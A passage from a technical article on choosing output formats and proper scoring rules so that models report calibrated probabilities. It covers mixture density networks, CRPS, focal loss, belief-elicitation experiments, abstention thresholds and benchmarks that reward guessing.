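A designer who wants a model to report its 60/40 belief needs an output format that can express that belief and a loss that rewards expressing it accurately. Which format is practical depends mostly on the size of the answer. A year or an angle has few enough possible values for a model to give each one a probability. GraphCast outputs about 86 million numbers per forecast, which makes it impossible to list every possible forecast, so a model with outputs that large has to sample possible forecasts instead.

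The simplest format divides the scale into bins and has the model give a probability to each. If the outcome falls in bin k, the loss is

−log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability for that bin. This is the pretraining loss of a language model, with bins in place of tokens. For the two strikes, the optimal output is 60% on the bin with 1920 and 40% on the bin with 1980. Bins suit angles too, because a circle divided into 36 sectors needs no cut. The same format lets a reward model output a spread of ratings instead of one score.

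Like the pretraining loss, this one ignores numerical distance, so the model has to learn from data that neighbouring bins tend to have similar probabilities. This is harder with narrow bins, which contain few examples each. Predicting several quantities together also multiplies the number of bins, so ten numbers with 100 bins each make 10²⁰ combinations. If a programmer turns the probabilities into one year by averaging the bins, the result is 1944 again and the benefit is lost.

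### Mixtures of bell curves

A mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994, avoids bins by describing the belief as a sum of bell curves. For each input, the network outputs a weight wₖ, a centre mₖ and a width sₖ for each curve. The loss is

−log [w₁N(y; m₁, s₁) + … + w_K N(y; m_K, s_K)],

where N(y; m, s) is the height at y of a normal curve with centre m and standard deviation s. The network can then report a 60% peak at 1920 and a 40% peak at 1980 with six numbers. *Learning Proposals for Practical Energy-Based Regression* (2021) points out that such a distribution is easy both to evaluate and to sample from, and *CEC-MMR* (2025), which proposes an alternative, still describes these networks as a prevalent tool for targets with several likely values.

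In practice, the curves often merge. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, describe how one curve can cover several peaks, centred on their average. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (2019) reports that this still happened with techniques meant to prevent it.

The merging happens because training gets stuck before it reaches the honest answer, even though the loss strongly favours that answer. On the two strikes, the lowest expected loss for a single curve is about 4.8, with its centre at 1944 and a standard deviation of 29 years. Two separate curves with a standard deviation of one year have an expected loss of about 1.6. With squared error, by contrast, better training only brings the output closer to 1944.

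Chen and colleagues therefore keep the goal and change the steps that training takes towards it. In ordinary training, the step size for a curve's centre depends on the curve's share of the current example divided by the square of the curve's width, so wide curves and curves with little weight hardly move. Their method cancels both effects by multiplying the step by the squared width and dividing it by the weight. In a test with two separate clusters of points, the ordinary method put one curve over both clusters, while the new method separated them. They report that training converges up to ten times faster with almost no extra computation.

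The formula has a second danger. If a curve is centred exactly on an outcome, its height there grows without limit as its width shrinks. Narrowing the two curves from one year to a hundredth of a year lowers the loss by another 4.6 without adding any information about the strike. Designers have to set a minimum width, or the network can earn a better score for precision its information does not support.

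### Several guesses, one score

Another approach lets the model give K guesses and scores only the nearest:

smallest of (y − x₁)², …, (y − x_K)².

With two guesses, the model answers "1920 and 1980" and its loss is zero whichever strike was meant. Averaging the two years therefore no longer lowers its loss.

The pull towards honest probabilities also disappears. The score is zero whether 1920 has a 60% chance or a 99% chance, and the user can't tell which from the output. The number of guesses matters too. If there were three equally likely strikes, in 1920, 1950 and 1980, the best two guesses would be 1920 and 1965 (or 1935 and 1980), so one of them would again be an average. With ten guesses and two strikes, eight guesses are spare. They can sit anywhere without raising the loss, and a user can't tell them from the two that matter. A guess that starts far from every outcome may never be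 the nearest, in which case training never moves it.

The method is therefore a reasonable way to generate candidates, such as the paths a pedestrian might take, if another component then assigns them probabilities. On its own, it rewards listing possibilities but not estimating how likely each one is.

### Scoring samples as a group

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does reward the right probabilities, and it works on samples. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the model's forecast. For an outcome y, the loss is

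average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|.

The first term is the samples' average absolute error, so on its own it would push every sample to the median. The second term rewards samples that differ from one another. It must be exactly half the average gap between samples for the two terms to balance at the true belief.

In the strikes example, if the forecast puts probability q on 1920 and the rest on 1980, the expected loss is 60(q² − 1.2q + 0.6), which is lowest at q = 0.6. Sampling in those proportions has an expected absolute error of 28.8 and a credit of 14.4, so its loss is 14.4, while answering 1920 every time has a loss of 24. Under plain absolute error, answering 1920 every time did better. For a forecast with a single value, the credit is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the CRPS can compare forecasts with and without probabilities on one scale.

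The energy score extends this to several numbers at once by replacing |X − y| with the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose a model that generates weather maps gives each of the two towns a storm with probability one half, but decides each town separately. A quarter of its maps will show two storms and another quarter none. The CRPS summed over both towns is the same for this forecast as for one in which every map has one storm, because both forecasts give each town the right probability. The energy score is about 0.43 for the first forecast and 0.35 for the second, where lower is better.

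Both scores penalize vagueness only mildly. Suppose that 1920 and 1980 are equally likely. Any single year from 1920 to 1980 has an expected CRPS of 30, and the honest forecast, with half its probability on each year, has 15. A forecast spread evenly over the whole sixty years has 20, which is two thirds of the possible improvement, even though nearly all of its probability lies on years that the model could rule out. The honest forecast still scores best, but the remaining improvement is modest, and a network with limited data may not learn to make it. The logarithmic loss for bins would penalize the evenly spread forecast much more.

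The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has trained a version of its AI weather model on a loss derived from the CRPS. The model takes random noise as an extra input, and different noise produces different forecasts.

### ANGLE, an energy score for directions

*ANGLE* (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty, July 2026) applied this idea to angles. Its network takes the input and random noise and outputs one direction. Fresh noise with the same input gives another sample from the same predicted distribution. An energy score on the circle compares the samples with the true direction and with each other.

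The obvious choice of distance, the length of the shorter arc, gives a score that is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose a forecast gives 0° and 180° equal odds. Whatever the true direction, its average arc distance from the samples is 90°, because its distances to 0° and 180° always add up to 180°. The average gap between two samples is also 90°, and half of that is subtracted, so the score is 90 − 45 = 45. A forecast that makes every direction equally likely also scores 45. So even when an object is known to lie along one axis, a model scores no better for forecasting the two directions along that axis than for forecasting all directions equally.

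Pathak and colleagues avoid the tie either by applying a suitable function to the arc distance or by using the chord, the straight line between two points on the circle, instead. They prove that the chord version is strictly proper. If the true belief is 0° or 180° with equal odds, the chord score is 0.5 for the forecast that matches this belief and about 0.64 for the one spread over every direction.

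They tested the method on photographs from PASCAL3D+, a collection of 36,697 images of objects such as cars, chairs and boats, where the task is to tell which way the object faces. With the better of two image networks, ANGLE's prediction was within 30° of the correct direction on 71% of the test images, averaged over the twelve kinds of object. The best other method was close behind at 69%, and older mixture models reached between 51% and 54%. Training the image network first to output a single arrow of length 1, with the cosine loss described above, may have limited the result. If that training discarded evidence for a second possible direction, the later stage could not recover it.

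For wind direction at 260 German weather stations, ANGLE had a CRPS of 11.5° and took about two seconds. The only other method that output a distribution had a CRPS of 12.6° and took about six hours. For 737 districts in India, ANGLE's CRPS was 17.1°, against 23.2° for the next best method. That method outputs a single direction, so its CRPS is just its average error. The share of districts within 30° was nearly equal, 78% for ANGLE and 77% for the other method, so most of ANGLE's gain came from reporting a distribution. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that ANGLE predicts wind direction more accurately. The six-hour method got only 3% of the Indian districts within 30°, where random guessing would get about 17%, so something probably went wrong in that run.

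ANGLE did less well outside its training region. When it was trained on the south and west of India and tested on the north and north-east, its predictions were within 30° for 31% of districts, compared with 36% for a simple linear method. Its CRPS was still the best, at 37.8°. The reported CRPS uses the plain arc distance, so it can't show whether the model had learned to distinguish two equally likely opposite directions from having no information about direction.

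ANGLE gives a single direction by taking the circular mean of 100 samples. If half of them are 60° and half are 300°, the answer is again 0°. For a user who wants one direction from such a model, the most likely one is a better choice than the mean, and looking at the samples is better still.

### Why squared error works inside a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate some of the sharpest pictures and weather maps available, even though most of them train on squared error. They can do this because the average they learn is not their final output.

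To train a diffusion model, developers take a real outcome y, add random noise and have the network estimate the noise from the result. With z for the noisy value, σ for the size of the noise and e for a standard normal random number,

z = y + σe, loss = (e − ê)²,

where ê is the network's estimate. Subtracting the estimated noise from z gives an estimate of y, so the two tasks are equivalent. Under squared error, the network learns the average of all the clean outcomes that could lie behind z.

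To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, making a new estimate after each step. Here are three moments in one possible run for the two strikes, again at odds of 60 to 40:

| Size of noise (years) | Noisy value | Chance that it came from 1920 | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1900 | 62% | 1943 |
| 20 | 1935 | 93% | 1924 |
| 5 | 1923 | Over 99.9% | 1920 |

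With heavy noise, the noisy value gives almost no information about the year, so the model's estimate is close to the average, 1944. But the model takes only a small step towards it. As the noise shrinks, the current value becomes evidence for one strike or the other. By the end only one year is plausible, and the estimate is that year. Which year depends on how the run happens to drift. If the estimates are exact and the steps small enough, 60% of runs end at 1920 and the rest at 1980. A model that stopped after a single step from pure noise and output its estimate would answer 1944 every time.

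The average estimate equals z plus σ² times the slope, at z, of the log density of noisy values, so each average shows the direction in which plausible values lie. A single average would lose the 60/40 belief, but the averages at all noise levels together determine it completely.

The method also has drawbacks. Each sample takes many runs of the network, and the model doesn't directly output the probability of a value such as 1920, so the user has to estimate it by drawing many samples and counting. And because sampling doubles the squared error, a team that uses squared error to compare single samples from a diffusion model with the predictions of a blurred model will tend to pick the blurred one.

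### Sharp samples and calibrated distributions

A sharp sample is a single output that could really occur, but a set of sharp samples can still be miscalibrated. A generator that always answers "1920" produces only sharp samples, and so does one that picks each of the two years half the time, but neither matches the 60/40 belief.

Subich and colleagues separated the two properties in their experiments. They grouped nine GraphCast forecasts started twelve hours apart and treated them as samples of the weather at one moment. The table gives the CRPS of these groups for three quantities five days ahead, where lower is better. Geopotential here measures how high a certain pressure level lies in the middle of the atmosphere.

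| Version of GraphCast | Geopotential (m²/s²) | Humidity (g/kg) | West–east wind (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Further training, squared error | 82.1 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Further training, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Repaired loss, six-hour forecasts only | 94.7 | 0.558 | 1.485 |
| Repaired loss, full training | 80.5 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

The fourth version keeps the fine detail that the original loses, but that detail was less often in the right place, and the version has the worst score in every column. Full training with the repaired loss fixed most of this, but the version trained on absolute error did better on humidity and wind, even though its maps were still too smooth. Nine forecasts of different ages are only a rough substitute for a proper set of samples, since the older ones are less accurate. Small differences in the table therefore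 mean little, but the fourth version trails by more than a small difference.

Forecasts can be well calibrated as a group even when each one has the usual blur. Subich and colleagues cite an example from Mahesh and colleagues, who built a large set of forecasts from 29 separately trained networks and varied starting conditions.

Which property matters depends on the use. An engineer who feeds a forecast storm into a flood model needs a storm of realistic strength, because two half-strength storms may cause no flood. An official deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know how likely such a storm is to hit it, which she can't learn from a single sharp map.

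## Choosing a score for stated probabilities

An official deciding whether to evacuate a town needs a figure, such as "a 30% chance that the storm hits". A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can still report 15% or 50%, and the scoring method determines whether doing so improves the forecaster's expected score.

She believes the storm will hit with probability q and reports probability p. The outcome x is 1 if the storm hits and 0 if it misses. A score is proper if, whatever her belief, no report has a lower expected loss than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definitions for rewards, with the inequalities reversed. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature uses both conventions. Here, lower scores are better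 unless a score is called a reward.

### Why the Brier and logarithmic scores are proper

The Brier score for a single event is the squared error (p − x)². Its expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This is the earlier formula for expected squared error, with q as the mean and q(1 − q) as the variance, so the best report is p = q. If the neighbour believes that the parcel has a 60% chance of being on the morning round, the expected loss is 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.25 for saying 70%, and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

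The logarithmic score is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The slope of its expected value, as p changes, is

−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / [p(1 − p)].

This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss falls until the report reaches the belief and rises afterwards. Both scores are therefore strictly proper.

The logarithmic score also works for any number of outcomes. Let qᵢ be the believed probabilities, all above zero, and pᵢ the reported ones. The expected loss from reporting qᵢ minus the expected loss from reporting pᵢ is the sum of qᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Since log t is never more than t − 1, this sum is at most the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The two expected losses are equal only if pᵢ = qᵢ for every outcome.

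Whether a score is strictly proper matters in practice. Suppose a score depends only on which outcome the forecaster rates most likely, with a penalty of 1 if that outcome doesn't occur. This score is proper, because no other report has a lower expected penalty than an honest one. But someone who believes an outcome is 60% likely does equally well by reporting 51% or 100%, so training on this score would give no incentive to state the probability accurately.

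A score can also seem sensible but be improper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion for choosing between statistical models that adds a model's stated variance to the squared error of its mean, so it appears to penalize both inaccuracy and vagueness. For the two strikes, at 60% for 1920 and 40% for 1980, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 864 + 864 = 1,728. Falsely claiming to be certain of the mean, 1944, halves the expected loss to 864 because the stated variance falls to zero.

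### Savage's curve

All proper scores for a yes-or-no event have the same structure, apart from some technical conditions. The representation named after Leonard Savage is easiest to state for rewards. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope G′, and pay

G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p) if the event happens,
G(p) − pG′(p) if it doesn't.

A bowl-shaped curve above a horizontal axis from 0 to 1 illustrates this. Reporting p selects the curve's tangent at p. The forecaster receives the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. Her expected reward is the tangent's height at her belief q, because weighting a straight line's heights at 1 and 0 by q and 1 − q gives its height at q.

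The curve is bowl-shaped, so no tangent rises above it, and her expected score at q can be at most the curve's height there. She gets that score by reporting q, which selects the tangent that touches the curve at q. If she misreports, she loses the vertical gap at q between the curve and the tangent she chose. If the curve has a straight stretch, all reports along it share one tangent and tie, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

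Choosing G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) does the same for the logarithmic score. A designer can create other scores by choosing different convex functions for G.

### From bluffing to hedging in one formula

Raising the distance between report and outcome to some power a gives a family of losses that contains the Brier score at a = 2. The expected loss is

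q(1 − p)ᵃ + (1 − q)pᵃ.

For a above 1, setting the slope to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = [q/(1 − q)]^(1/(a − 1)).

The best report has odds equal to the believed odds raised to the power 1/(a − 1). A belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. At a = 1.5 the power is 2, so the best report has odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. At a = 3 the power is one half, so the best report has odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

| Exponent a | Belief 60% | Belief 80% | Belief 99% | Effect |
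|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Bluff |
| 1.5 | 69% | 94% | 99.99% | Bluff |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 99% | Honest |
| 3 | 55% | 67% | 91% | Hedge |
| 4 | 53% | 61% | 82% | Hedge |

A high exponent penalizes large errors heavily. At a = 3, someone who says 80% receives a penalty of 0.512 if the event fails to happen and only 0.008 if it happens, so she has reason to lower her stated probability, accepting a slightly larger penalty in the likely case to reduce the penalty in the unlikely one. A low exponent gives her reason to raise it, removing the last few points of error in the likely case at the risk of a larger error in the unlikely one.

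Except at 50%, none of these reports crosses the halfway line, so a classifier trained with any of these scores would pick the same answers and have the same accuracy. A developer who checks only accuracy would not notice the distortion. When a is above 1, anyone who knows the exponent can recover the belief by raising the reported odds to the power a − 1. At a = 1 the belief can't be recovered, because 51% and 99% both become 100%.

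### Label smoothing and focal loss

Machine-learning developers often shift the optimal probabilities deliberately, or at least knowingly. Label smoothing changes the target. With K possible classes, the usual version gives the correct class a target of 1 − ε + ε/K instead of 1, and gives every other class ε/K instead of 0. Under the logarithmic loss, the optimal report for a class with believed probability q is then

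(1 − ε)q + ε/K.

With ε = 0.1 and two classes, a belief of 80% becomes 77% and certainty becomes 95%. With ten classes, certainty becomes 91%. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, the same setting trains the model to put almost 10% of the probability on continuations that it may have good reason to rule out. As with the power losses, a user who knows ε can undo the shift.

Focal loss changes the formula. It multiplies the logarithmic loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class:

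−(1 − p)^γ log p.

Focal loss was designed to concentrate training on hard examples, particularly in object detection, where easy background regions vastly outnumber objects. It equals the ordinary logarithmic loss when its parameter γ is 0. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that for any γ above 0 it still favours the most likely class but is no longer strictly proper. With two classes, the optimal report is always underconfident unless the belief is 50% or certain. At γ = 2, for example, the optimal report for a belief of 80% is about 63%. With many classes, the optimal report can also be overconfident when even the most likely class has a low probability.

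Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derived a formula that recovers the belief from the optimal report. With two classes and γ = 2, a reported 70% corresponds to a belief of about 91%. They tested the formula on image classifiers. For a 110-layer network trained in the standard way, it improved calibration on photographs of house numbers but worsened it on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

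The proposed explanation is that large networks trained on limited data tend to become overconfident because they fit the training labels too closely. Focal loss pushes them toward underconfidence, so the two errors can cancel. On CIFAR10, the best-calibrated setting was γ = 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers, and it rose to 3 when the largest network was trained on only a tenth of the data. This is a practical argument for using an improper loss, but the right amount of hedging depends on how badly the network overfits, which changes with the model and the data. On most of 30 further datasets, the plain logarithmic loss gave better calibration than focal loss.

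### Proper scores disagree about errors

The best report is the same under any two strictly proper scores, but the scores can rank wrong reports very differently. This difference matters because trained models are always somewhat wrong.

The Brier score barely penalizes a model for reporting a rare danger as negligible. Suppose a reactor fault has a 1% chance of occurring and a model reports 0.01%. Compared with reporting the honest figure, this raises the model's expected loss by about 1% under the Brier score and about 65% under the logarithmic score.

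But the logarithmic score has no upper limit, whereas the Brier loss for one event is at most 1. A model that reports 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic loss, and no number of good forecasts can offset it. Errors in the data can therefore add a lot to the total loss. If a model puts 99.99% on the correct answer and an annotator has mistakenly marked that answer wrong, the loss is 9.2, about the same as the model's total loss on 92,000 correctly marked answers at the same confidence.

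How people use the forecast explains the difference. Suppose each resident of the town leaves if the stated chance of a storm is above a personal threshold c. A resident receives a penalty of c for leaving needlessly and 1 − c for staying when the storm hits. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is c(1 − q) for leaving and (1 − c)q for staying, so leaving is better exactly when q is above c. An honest forecast states q, so it leads every resident to the choice with the lower average penalty.

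In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) describe every proper score for two outcomes as a mixture of such charges, one for each decision threshold. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The logarithmic score weights a threshold c by 1/[c(1 − c)], so a resident who leaves at 1% counts about 25 times as much as one who leaves at 50%. Selecting a proper score therefore means choosing whose decisions matter most. The logarithmic score makes more sense for a model that screens for rare disasters, provided the labels are accurate.

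Dividing probabilities into ranges can also make a proper score improper. Many weather services publish ranges such as "10–20%" instead of exact figures. An obvious way to score a range is to apply the Brier score to its midpoint. Mitchell and Ferro prove in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that this is proper only if all the ranges have the same width. If the choices include "0–10%" and "10–50%", a forecaster who believes the probability is 15% gets a better expected score by announcing "0–10%", even though that range excludes 15%, because 15% is ten points from its midpoint and fifteen from the midpoint of the higher range.

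### Too wide or too narrow

*Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) showed that the common proper scores for numerical forecasts also differ in whether they penalize a forecast more for being too spread out or too concentrated. The table gives the increase in expected loss when the true distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the forecast has the right centre but the wrong width.

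| Forecast's standard deviation | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.81 | +0.046 |
| 2 | +0.32 | +0.092 |

The logarithmic score penalizes the narrow forecast much more than the wide one, but the CRPS, which scores a group of samples, penalizes the wide one twice as heavily as the narrow one. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that the CRPS favours the narrower forecast when both are stretched or squeezed versions of the same distribution, whatever its shape. The logarithmic score usually favours the wider one.

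This effect can change rankings. Among ten leading teams that forecast Covid-19 deaths in US states, the four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS. A developer who selects models by CRPS can therefore expect the selected models to lean somewhat towards overconfidence, even though the score is proper.

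### What a forecaster should do when unsure of her own forecast

Under any proper score, a forecaster expects to score best by reporting her belief. The right report is less obvious when her model gives 60% but she suspects the real figure might be 90%. If she finds the two equally plausible, her belief is 75%, and she should report that.

Doubt is harder to express when the forecast is a whole distribution, because the output format may not be able to represent it. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a bell curve's standard deviation is either 0.5 or 2, with equal odds. Her belief is a mixture of a narrow curve and a wide one, and reporting that mixture is optimal under both the logarithmic score and the CRPS. If the software accepts only a single bell curve, the best standard deviation to report is about 1.46 under the logarithmic score and about 1.15 under the CRPS.

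Buchweitz and colleagues study a more general version, in which conditions may change after training, and call the adjustment hedging. Its direction depends on both the score and the distribution. For exponentially distributed waiting times, the CRPS rewards widening the forecast, while a quadratic score on the density rewards narrowing it. Widening a forecast to express real doubt is not an evasive hedge in the sense used here. But when the best amount of widening depends on which score is used, the format can't express the whole belief, and it is better to use a format that can than to search for a score that happens to give a reasonable width.

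### Payments, prizes and curves

The proofs assume that the forecaster wants the lowest expected loss, but people who are paid for forecasts may want something else. Suppose a forecaster receives an amount proportional to 1 − (p − x)², and an extra dollar matters less to her the more she already has. If she values the payment in proportion to its square root, she should report a belief of 80% as about 74%. She accepts a slightly lower average payment to make the worst result less bad. Economists long explained cautious reports in experiments this way.

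A training algorithm is not risk-averse in this way, but a developer can create the same problem by applying a nonlinear function to each forecast's score before averaging. Taking the square root of the average Brier score is harmless, because the same reports minimise both. But if the developer takes the square root of each forecast's loss first, the average becomes the absolute error, which rewards overstating confidence.

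Prizes for the best forecaster are worse. Suppose 101 forecasters each believe that five independent events have a 60% chance of happening, and the lowest total Brier score wins. If they all report 60%, they tie, and each has about a 1% chance of the prize. If one of them instead reports 100% for all five, she wins outright whenever all five happen, which has a probability of 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Her expected loss per event rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but her chance of winning rises nearly eightfold. Because coming second is worth no more than coming last, she has an incentive to exaggerate. A training method that samples many forecasts for a question and reinforces only the best-scoring one creates the same incentive.

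Scoring forecasts against a fixed reference can also reward hedging. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which divides the improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, however, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

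### An experiment in which explaining the incentives backfired

A well-known way to correct for risk aversion is to pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize. However much or little someone values money, a higher chance of winning eight dollars is better than a lower one. One version of this method, the binarized scoring rule, had become a standard tool in economics when *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether it worked.

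Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned that a computer would choose a red or a blue urn, and that the probability of red was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, depending on the round. They then had to report that same probability, so a wrong report could hardly come from faulty reasoning about evidence. A report of p gave them a chance of 1 − (1 − p)² of winning eight dollars if the urn was red, and 1 − p² if it was blue. This rule turns the Brier score into a lottery. Each student did this in ten rounds, and also made further guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn.

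All the students were told that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. The versions of the experiment, with about 60 students each, differed in what else the students learned about the payment.

| What students saw | Wrong reports, all probabilities | Wrong reports, excluding 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
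| A description of the payment rule, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only the statement that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives roughly doubled the number of false reports and changed their direction. When the true probability was not 50%, students who saw the exact chances moved their report towards the centre 28% of the time and towards the nearer end of the scale 17% of the time, compared with 6% and 11% for students who did not see them. In another version, students learned their chances only from feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

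The payoffs suggest why. With a true probability of 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely, but it can look like a good trade because it loses 5 points on red and gains 15 on blue. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance with either urn, and some students wrote afterwards that they had chosen it for that reason. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. The calculator reduced false reports, so difficulty with the arithmetic caused some of them, but they remained more common than among students who had seen no figures.

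Danz and colleagues then removed the forecasting task and asked 162 people to choose between the pairs of chances. Most failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. The ordinary quadratic score had a similar problem. When the true probability was not 50%, 39.2% of reports were false among people given information about the incentives, compared with 25.6% among people not given it.

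The distortion can change a study's conclusion. In an online replication of an earlier experiment on competition, when participants saw no payoff figures, men rated their chance of coming first 15 points higher than women did, after adjusting for performance. When participants saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a 2024 review by the same economists, concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

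The flat incentive near the honest report carries over to a trained model, but the psychology probably doesn't, because a network does not read a payoff table and choose the safer-looking column. Misreporting a probability by ten points lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, and it worsens a model's expected Brier score by the same 0.01. There is little pressure to get the last few points right, and a weak preference from some other part of the objective can outweigh it. Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions with stronger incentives, such as which outcome is most likely, or whether a probability exceeds the threshold that matters for a decision. This gives up detail that the user may not need.

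### Next-word prediction is a logarithmic score

The pretraining loss for language models is the logarithmic score, the most widely used proper score in machine learning. Each token in the vocabulary is a possible outcome, so the proof for several outcomes applies. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that the probabilities that minimise this loss need no correction.

The result extends from single tokens to whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Suppose texts that match a question about the factory strike continue with "1920" 60% of the time and "1980" 40% of the time. The honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.67. Moving half of the probability to "1944" raises the loss to 1.37, and putting all of it on "1944" makes the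 loss infinite, even though 1944 is the best answer under squared error.

Pretraining therefore spreads probability over the possible answers instead of averaging them. A pretrained model gives a vague answer such as "in the early twentieth century" because it has learned that people write such phrases in that kind of context, not because the loss rewards a compromise between possible dates. It produces these phrases about as often as people do.

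The result concerns probabilities inside the model, but a reader sees only text. If the developer samples from the model, six users in ten read "1920" and four read "1980", and only someone who asks many times can see the 60/40 split. If the developer always takes the most likely continuation, everyone reads "1920" every time. Either way, the model can be perfectly calibrated while each answer shows no sign of uncertainty.

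The most likely string can even give the less likely answer. Suppose the 60% for 1920 is split equally between "1920" and "It was in 1920", while all 40% for 1980 is on "1980". The most likely string is then "1980", with 40% against 30% for each of the others. A developer therefore has to add up the probabilities of strings that mean the same thing before comparing answers.

A proper score on tokens also does not make a written percentage honest, because the model learns to predict it like any other text. To make it honest, a later stage of training has to score the percentage against whether the answer was right. Without such a score, later training can undo the calibration achieved in pretraining. Under a correctness reward, always answering "1920" does better than sampling between the two years, so training pushes the model's probability for "1920" towards 100%, even though the model has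 learned nothing new about the strike.

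## Setting the payment for "I don't know"

Under a correctness reward, a model that gives 1920 a 60% chance should answer "1920", and it should still do so at 2%. To make abstention worthwhile, the designer has to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. The size of the gap determines how sure the model should be before it answers.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

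p − L(1 − p).

This beats the zero for abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

| Penalty L | Confidence threshold | Expected score for "1920" at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

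With a 60% belief, the model should therefore answer at L = 1 and abstain at L = 3.

Only the position of the abstention score between the other two matters. A scheme that pays 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining has the same threshold as L = 3. For any three scores, the threshold is

(abstention − wrong) / (correct − wrong).

The committed honest answer is "1920, 60% likely". "1920" alone hides the model's doubt, and "I don't know" also withholds its best guess. A penalty for wrong answers lets the designer choose between overconfidence and withheld information according to how much harm each does, but the reader still can't tell an answer that the model holds at 76% confidence from one that it holds at 99%.

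### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Scoring rules affect models even when nobody trains on them directly. Kalai and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature* paper that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, so a benchmark that rewards guessing produces models that guess. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with factual errors, so "I don't know" can still score below a fabricated answer.

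Their clearest example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. With a penalty of 1 per error, it scores −0.56 and GPT-5-mini scores −0.05.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into each question, which they call an open rubric. When told that only correct answers earned credit and asked for its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose about 6 points to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini, but its errors rose 56 points to 76.7%. Most of its earlier abstentions had therefore been sensible.

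They then tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Each cell in the table below gives the model's average score without this check, followed by its average score with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
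| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

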